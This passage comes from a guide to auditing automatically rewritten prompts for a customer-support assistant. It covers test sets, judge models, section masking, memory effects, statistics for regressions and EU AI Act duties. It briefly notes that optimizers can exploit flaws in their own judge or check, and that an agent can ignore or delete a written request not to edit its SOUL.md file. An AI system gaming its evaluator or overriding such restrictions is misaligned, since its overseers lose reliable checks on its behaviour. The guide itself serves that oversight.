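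Commey recommends breaking each vague wish into properties that a program or a person can check. For a system that answers from documents, "accurate" could mean that the retrieved pages support every claim, that dates and numbers match the source, and that the system declines to answer when the sources are insufficient. "Helpful" could mean that it responds within five seconds, suggests a next step and avoids jargon.

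Unwritten requirements take more work. The dishwasher designer can read 50 answers produced under the seed prompt and list everything she would be sorry to lose. Support staff can tell her which mistakes led to complaints, and a language model can suggest more candidates for her to accept or reject. The list should also include running cost, response time and refusals. She should date it, since her criteria may change.

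The test set needs ordinary questions in their usual proportions. It also needs separate groups for rare but important cases, such as questions the manual doesn't cover, questions in other languages and repairs to a machine that is plugged in. Commey suggests 50 to 200 cases, kept under version control alongside the prompts, so that developers can run them after every change. Sets of this size catch only large regressions. If a rewrite breaks some cases and repairs none, at least six must break before the drop is statistically significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level. Six cases are 6 percentage points on a set of 100, but 1.5 on a set of 400.

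The optimizer must never see these items, and the designer needs new ones if she revises the prompt after looking at the results.

### Comparing the outputs

The task model answers every test item under both prompts, with the same model version, output limit, tools and surrounding software that customers will use. In Han and Kim's study, the output limit alone determined whether the optimized prompts looked harmful or harmless. A second run with a generous output limit helps find the cause of a regression, and running the seed prompt twice shows how much results vary between identical runs.

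Some requirements have no answer key, but the designer can still check whether the assistant's answers are consistent. Commey describes metamorphic testing, in which the assistant receives the same question in different words and should give equivalent answers. If the rewritten prompt makes the assistant recommend salt for one phrasing and not for another, something is wrong.

The comparison should include any software that uses the outputs. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system scores patients' surgical risk and two others use the score to adjust anaesthetic advice and alarm thresholds. An update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients, but the other two systems may now receive values outside the range on which their makers validated them. Likewise, if the dishwasher company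 feeds the assistant's answers to a program that orders spare parts, the audit should check the orders.

Next, a different judge model should grade the answers without knowing which prompt produced them, in case the optimizer found wording that its own judge model overrates. Summarizing earlier studies, Commey reports that judge models' grades correlate with human grades at 0.70 to 0.85, and that grading 1,000 outputs costs $10 to $50 with a judge model and over $1,000 with people. A reasonable compromise is for people to grade the answers on which the two judge models disagree, plus a random sample of the rest, since both models can make the same mistake.

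A judge model that once agreed with people may stop doing so. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) call this judge drift in *PromptOps*, and note that it can happen even if the judge model never changes, because users start to ask different things. Their system compares the judge model's scores with human reference grades and updates its prompt on a schedule, or when the error over the most recent grades passes a threshold. In tests on German and English shopping conversations, updates could restore agreement after an artificial shift in the grades, but no optimizer or schedule worked best everywhere. The dishwasher designer should check her judge model against human grades from time to time, and score both prompts with the same version of it. Otherwise she could mistake a change in the judge model for a change in the assistant.

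### Taking the prompt apart

The designer should check the new prompt against the list of requirements, because sanitization worked less reliably when the sanitizer had only a general idea of what to look for. For each sentence, she can ask whether it forbids something the seed prompt allowed or allows something the seed prompt forbade.

Removing one section at a time then gives evidence about what each section does. HAPO, the optimizer by Chen and colleagues, does something similar automatically. It splits the prompt into segments, masks each one in turn and calculates

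contribution of a segment = average over failed items of (loss without the segment − loss with it).

HAPO masks each segment and calculates the change in loss, but only for items that the task model gets wrong. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, masking can only fix these items or leave them wrong, so it can reveal segments that cause errors but not those that prevent them. An audit needs to find both kinds, so it should use the whole test set and check every requirement. Masking each of eight sections on 400 items takes 3,200 extra runs of the task model. Because two sections can do the same job, the designer should also test removing similar sections together before she deletes either.

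### Tracing and undoing the edits

Each entry in the log should contain the old and new text, the date, the model version, who or what proposed the edit, the failures that prompted it, and the test results before and after. If an agent wrote the reason for an edit, the designer should check it like any other claim. She can also use the log to compare the latest version with the seed prompt and catch gradual losses.

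If an assistant has a memory, restoring the prompt file alone may not undo a change, as in Tallam's experiment. The designer should therefore run the test set on all four combinations of old and new prompt with old and new memory. The following invented figures show how often the assistant guesses when the manual has no answer.

| | Empty memory | Accumulated memory |
|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt | 4% | 21% |
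| Rewritten prompt | 5% | 30% |

The rewrite alone adds 1 point and the memory alone adds 17, but together they add 26, so each makes the other's effect worse. Restoring the seed prompt without clearing the memory would still leave the assistant guessing on 21% of these questions. A company that tested both prompts with an empty memory would have found only the 1-point difference.

### Whether a small regression is real

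Suppose an audit checks 400 answers to see whether each cites the right page. If the rewritten instruction causes 12 new violations and fixes 4 old ones, the net regression is (12 − 4) / 400, or 2 percentage points.

A sign test shows how easily chance could produce this result. It ignores the 384 items that didn't change. If the two prompts were equally good, each of the 16 changed items would be as likely to be a repair as a new violation, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of at least 12 heads in 16 tosses is

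(1,820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1) / 65,536 = 0.038,

where the numbers in brackets count the ways to get 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16 heads. An equally lopsided result in favour of repairs would have been just as surprising, so the two-sided p-value is twice this, or about 0.08.

This result misses the usual 5% threshold, but it doesn't show the rewrite is harmless. A rough 95% interval for the net regression is 0 to 4 points. With 800 items and the same proportions (24 new violations and 8 repairs), p would be about 0.007.

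If the designer can't collect more items, she can still read the 12 violations. If they all involve one product, the fault may be easy to fix. Her decision should also depend on what she would lose. She might accept a 2-point drop in correct citations for a large gain in accuracy, but she shouldn't accept a 2-point rise in dangerous advice, whatever the p-value.

The sign test assumes that items are independent, so five phrasings of one question provide little more evidence than one. Testing many requirements also makes false alarms more likely. With five independent requirements and a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. A threshold of 1% for each requirement lowers this to about 5% but makes real regressions harder to detect. Retesting any suspicious requirement on fresh items is usually better.

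### Violations too rare for the test set

Some violations are unacceptable even if they are rare, such as advice to open the casing of a machine that is plugged in. If the true rate is q, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent items is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result:

q ≈ 3 / n.

A clean result on 300 items could therefore still mean a violation rate as high as about 1%, or 100 cases a month for a company that answers 10,000 questions a month. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 items with no violations, or about 4,700 with one.

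At the prices in Commey's summary, grading 3,000 answers would cost $30 to $150 with a judge model and over $3,000 with human graders. But if the judge model misses 30% of violations, finding none in 3,000 answers rules out only violation rates above about 1 in 700.

Testing the risky situation directly takes far fewer items. Suppose 2% of customer questions are about repairs inside the casing. A random sample of 3,000 questions would contain only about 60 of these. If the designer collects 300 such questions and finds no dangerous advice in the answers, the rate of dangerous advice for this type of question is at most about 1%. The rate over all questions is then at most about 2% of 1%, or 1 in 5,000. This estimate holds only if the 2% is accurate and the dangerous advice doesn't appear in answers to other questions.

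### Limiting what a rewrite may change

An audit finds drift after it has happened. A company can also restrict the rewriting, for example by limiting how much the wording may change.

*POaaS* uses such caps, although it corrects users' individual queries rather than standing instructions. It normally rejects a paraphrase whose lexical drift exceeds 0.08, but allows up to 0.18 for any edit of a clean query. The edited text can be at most 2.4 times as long as the original. With a small Llama model, average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks rose from 63.7% to 66.0%. The corrections added an average of 0.95 seconds and 48 tokens per query.

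Three ordinary optimizers lowered accuracy to between 48.8% and 59.8% in the same test, and their prompts added 2,840 to 4,180 tokens. The small model had to optimize the prompts as well as do the task, which may explain these results. None of the experiments removed the caps from POaaS, so the caps' contribution is unknown.

A cap on wording changes is a weak guarantee because a tiny edit can reverse an instruction. Suppose the seed prompt reads, "Answer the customer's question from the manual. You must cite the page. If the manual does not cover the question, say so." Changing "must" to "may" makes the citation optional. By the POaaS formula, this edit has a drift of about 0.05, or just under 0.08 if "must" and "may" count as content words. Both values pass the strictest limit. In a page-long prompt, the drift would be close to zero.

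POaaS therefore also adds a penalty when numbers, quotations or links disappear. If a prompt had no other such items, this penalty would block TextGrad's change from "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". Separate guard models are supposed to reject paraphrases that drop a constraint, and they, rather than the similarity score, would have to catch the change to "may".

Another option is to lock some passages and let the optimizer edit only the rest. Kleinkop and colleagues tested one method that rewrites only the scoring rubric in a judge model's prompt. If the dishwasher designer locked her sentences about citations and missing answers, the optimizer couldn't delete them, but it could still add a sentence elsewhere that contradicts them.

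For agents, the equivalent is a read-only file. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week and gave none of them write access to its SOUL.md. The study had no comparison group of agents that could edit the file, so it can't show whether this prevented drift or what drawbacks it had. It does show that the file is worth protecting, because when only SOUL.md varied, the average message ranged from 9 to 261 words, compared with 92 for the default file. Each version ran on a single agent, but chance is unlikely to explain a 28-fold difference.

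Making SOUL.md read-only doesn't prevent drift through memory, and it blocks useful edits, such as those that made some agents harder to attack in the earlier Moltbook test. The operating system or scaffold has to enforce the restriction, because an agent can ignore or delete a written request not to edit the file.

Human approval allows useful edits but takes up a reviewer's time. If an agent proposes ten edits a day and each takes two minutes to review, the total is about 120 hours a year. Reviewers who see mostly harmless edits may start to approve them without reading closely and miss a gradual drift in one direction. It may work better to collect the edits in a draft and review the combined changes since the last approved version once a week, together with fresh test results.

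### Scoring several requirements together

The designer can also put more of her requirements into the score, which is called multi-objective optimization. She then has to decide how to trade one requirement against another. Suppose the optimizer finds these three prompts:

| Prompt | Correct answers | Correct citations |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 60% |
| B | 84% | 82% |
| C | 80% | 98% |

The simplest score is a weighted average of the two columns. A wins if correct answers have more than 76% of the weight, and C wins if they have less. No weighting selects B, although neither A nor C beats it on both requirements. If the designer instead asks for the most accurate prompt with at least 80% correct citations, she gets B. She could also keep all three, as GEPA does with prompts that do well on different questions, and choose one after reading some answers from each.

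The loss in accuracy depends on the method and the requirements, and was as high as 14 points for TextGrad with Han and Kim's in-loop gate. The search must also check every candidate's outputs against each additional requirement. Once a requirement counts toward the score, the optimizer can exploit flaws in its check too, so the audit should use a different check.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

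The EU AI Act has rules for AI systems that change after release, but those discussed here apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for purposes listed in the Act, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. An assistant that answers questions about dishwashers would not normally count as high-risk.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, postponed the main duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A high-risk system already on the market by the date that applies to it comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

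According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against such feedback loops. An agent that stores notes on its own answers and reads them the next day could create such a loop. But the rule covers only biased outputs, so it doesn't address every form of drift.

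The Act also covers substantial modification, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating that a high-risk system meets the requirements. The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment, according to the Commission's *Article 43* page.

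A prompt change could probably count as a substantial modification, since the definition doesn't distinguish between changes to code, model weights and text. CERRE suggests that official guidance should list the kinds of change that may affect compliance, including "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities". CERRE's work on the subject had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft. The Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* page notes, and was still preparing them in June 2026.

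A prompt can also give a system a new purpose. In one of CERRE's examples, a company sends job applicants' CVs to a general-purpose AI system with a prompt template that produces a ranked shortlist. The company then becomes the provider of a high-risk system, although it hasn't changed the underlying technology. Smaller edits are harder to classify. If a personnel department adjusts the weights for ranking candidates in the vendor's settings, the risks may shift without any change to code or training data. CERRE treats this case as ambiguous, and rewording a prompt that screens applicants seems equally uncertain.

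The European Commission's *Recital 128* page says that changes in a system that continues to learn are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the time of the conformity assessment. The recital describes learning as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions. That description seems to fit an agent that edits its own files, but it is less clear whether it fits a system whose developer runs GEPA once a year.

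A provider that wants to rely on this exemption should describe the rewriting loop in the initial assessment, including which passages may change, which tests each new version must pass and which results lead to rejection. If a later change goes beyond that plan and counts as substantial, the provider needs a new assessment. However, CERRE notes that general EU guidance on product rules does not require companies to repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect. The item-by-item comparison could help a provider show which aspects are unaffected.
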